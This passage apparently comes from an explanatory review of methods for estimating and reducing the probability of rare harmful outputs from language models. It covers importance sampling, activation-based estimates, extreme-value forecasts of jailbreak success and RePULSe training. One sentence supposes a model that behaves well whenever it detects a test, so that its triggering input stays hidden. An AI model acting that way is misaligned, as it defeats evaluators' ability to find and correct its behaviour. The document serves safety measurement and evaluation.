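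Some of their estimates are much lower than that. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. A reworded version of the request gave 1.5 × 10^-3, about 300 million times as high. Angell and colleagues interpret such differences as sensitivity to wording. Ordinary sampling supported their highest estimates, but it can't check one as low as 10^-12. A proposal that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer would also produce a tiny estimate.

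Yang and colleagues therefore tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. The method adjusts a copy of the model's weights to make the event more common, using a smooth training signal that requires no examples of the event. For one family of events, in which particular tokens had to appear, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10^-7, even with training included. With GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate after training kept 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across these events. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in five million.

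### Estimates that need no example

All these samplers have to find at least one case before they can give a positive estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, compares importance sampling with methods that don't need to find one. Both estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular token. Only the input is random here, because the model always outputs its most probable next token.

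Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they ran the model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 (2^16) times, so plain sampling would usually miss even the most common of these tokens.

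The alternative to importance sampling is to extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input. The better of the two methods tested splits the final activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token, so it can be above zero even if none of the real inputs produced that token.

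Both importance sampling methods beat this approach, which beat a simpler extrapolation based on a bell curve. The bell-curve method was barely better than always guessing the best constant, the baseline Wu and Hilton use to represent plain sampling.

This ranking depends partly on how they scored the estimates. Their error measure is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. The error is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens.

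Parulekar and Liu rescored the methods with a measure that allows zeros. When it penalised over- and underestimates about equally, their activation-based method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with the method that recombines activations on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination beat their method because recombination tends to overestimate. So importance sampling won the original comparison, but with help that a developer estimating an unknown risk would not have.

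Wu and Hilton had other reasons to want methods that need no example. An example can be infeasible to find even when the probability is easy to estimate. For instance, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating the output as random gives its probability. They were also concerned that if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a search might never find the input that triggers its bad behaviour.

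A developer could also use such methods to train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the bad cases the search has found, while an activation-based estimate could reduce cases that nobody has found. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), later work from the same centre, shows that a calculation without any samples can beat sampling on wide, untrained neural networks. It is unclear how well the approach would work on a trained language model.

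### Forecasting from a smaller test

A developer also needs to know what will happen across many different prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest p grows with the number of queries.

Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that −ln(−ln p) for the worst query rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^-5, then the tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.83, from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 8.0, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about one in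 3,000.

They tested the method on queries asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

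The forecasts depend on future queries resembling those in the test, which they may not if attackers adapt. The largest extrapolation was a factor of about 1,000, far less than the step from a small test to billions of queries. For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues also used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but doesn't count other wordings.

Angell and colleagues replaced this shortcut with reweighted estimates that cover any answer their judge labels harmful. They applied a forecasting method based on the same theory to 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest, and found the predictions reliable. However, the same judge scored both groups. If it wrongly flags the answers to certain requests, those requests can dominate the forecast, which would still appear accurate in this test.

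### Training the behaviour away

Zhao and colleagues (2025) call their method of training against rare bad outputs RePULSe. A high reward here means a good answer, so they tilt towards low rewards, with weights p(x) exp(−β r(x)), where β is the tilt strength. The distribution p is the model in its current state, so the tilt keeps finding whatever bad outputs remain. To the usual training loss they add

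α × (average of ln p(x) over the tilted samples)

where α sets how much this term counts. Minimising the loss then lowers the probability of the bad samples while the usual part keeps the average reward high. A second network, trained at the same time, proposes the samples.

After the two-token toy test described earlier, the next tests of RePULSe used two small chat models, SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion, both trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe generally achieved a better trade-off than the standard methods between the average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, and the rate of bad outputs. It did so with half as many updates to the chat model, because half of its samples went to the search for bad outputs. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with specially optimised prompt endings, although this test used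 only ten prompts.

The improvement depended on training the models nearly to completion. With a weaker KL penalty, when the models still had much to learn, standard methods with twice as many updates did far better. The evaluation also can't show that a behaviour has become extremely rare. Each trained Llama model produced 10,000 test answers, so even zero bad answers would be compatible with a rate of 0.03%.

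Zhao and colleagues also used the training reward model to identify bad test answers. They set a strict threshold because nonsense and irrelevant answers often received low rewards too, though usually not the very lowest. This threshold applied only to the evaluation, whereas in training the tilt gives extra weight to every low-reward text. The method therefore also makes nonsense less likely, and it would do the same to any sensible answer that the reward model wrongly scores low.

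False positives of the first kind mostly waste effort, since training the model to avoid nonsense does little harm. The second kind can damage the model. With the classifier from the earlier example, 79% of the flagged training samples would train the model to avoid harmless text, possibly including harmless mentions of minority groups.

The usual measurements could make this look like a success. If training removed all the harmless flagged texts and none of the toxic ones, the flagged rate would fall from 1.27% to 0.27%, an apparent improvement of nearly 80% with no change in toxicity. If training also reduced toxicity, false positives would make up a growing share of the samples, as in the earlier detoxification example. It would therefore make sense to have people check a sample of the training texts throughout training, and to stop when most of the texts being removed are harmless.
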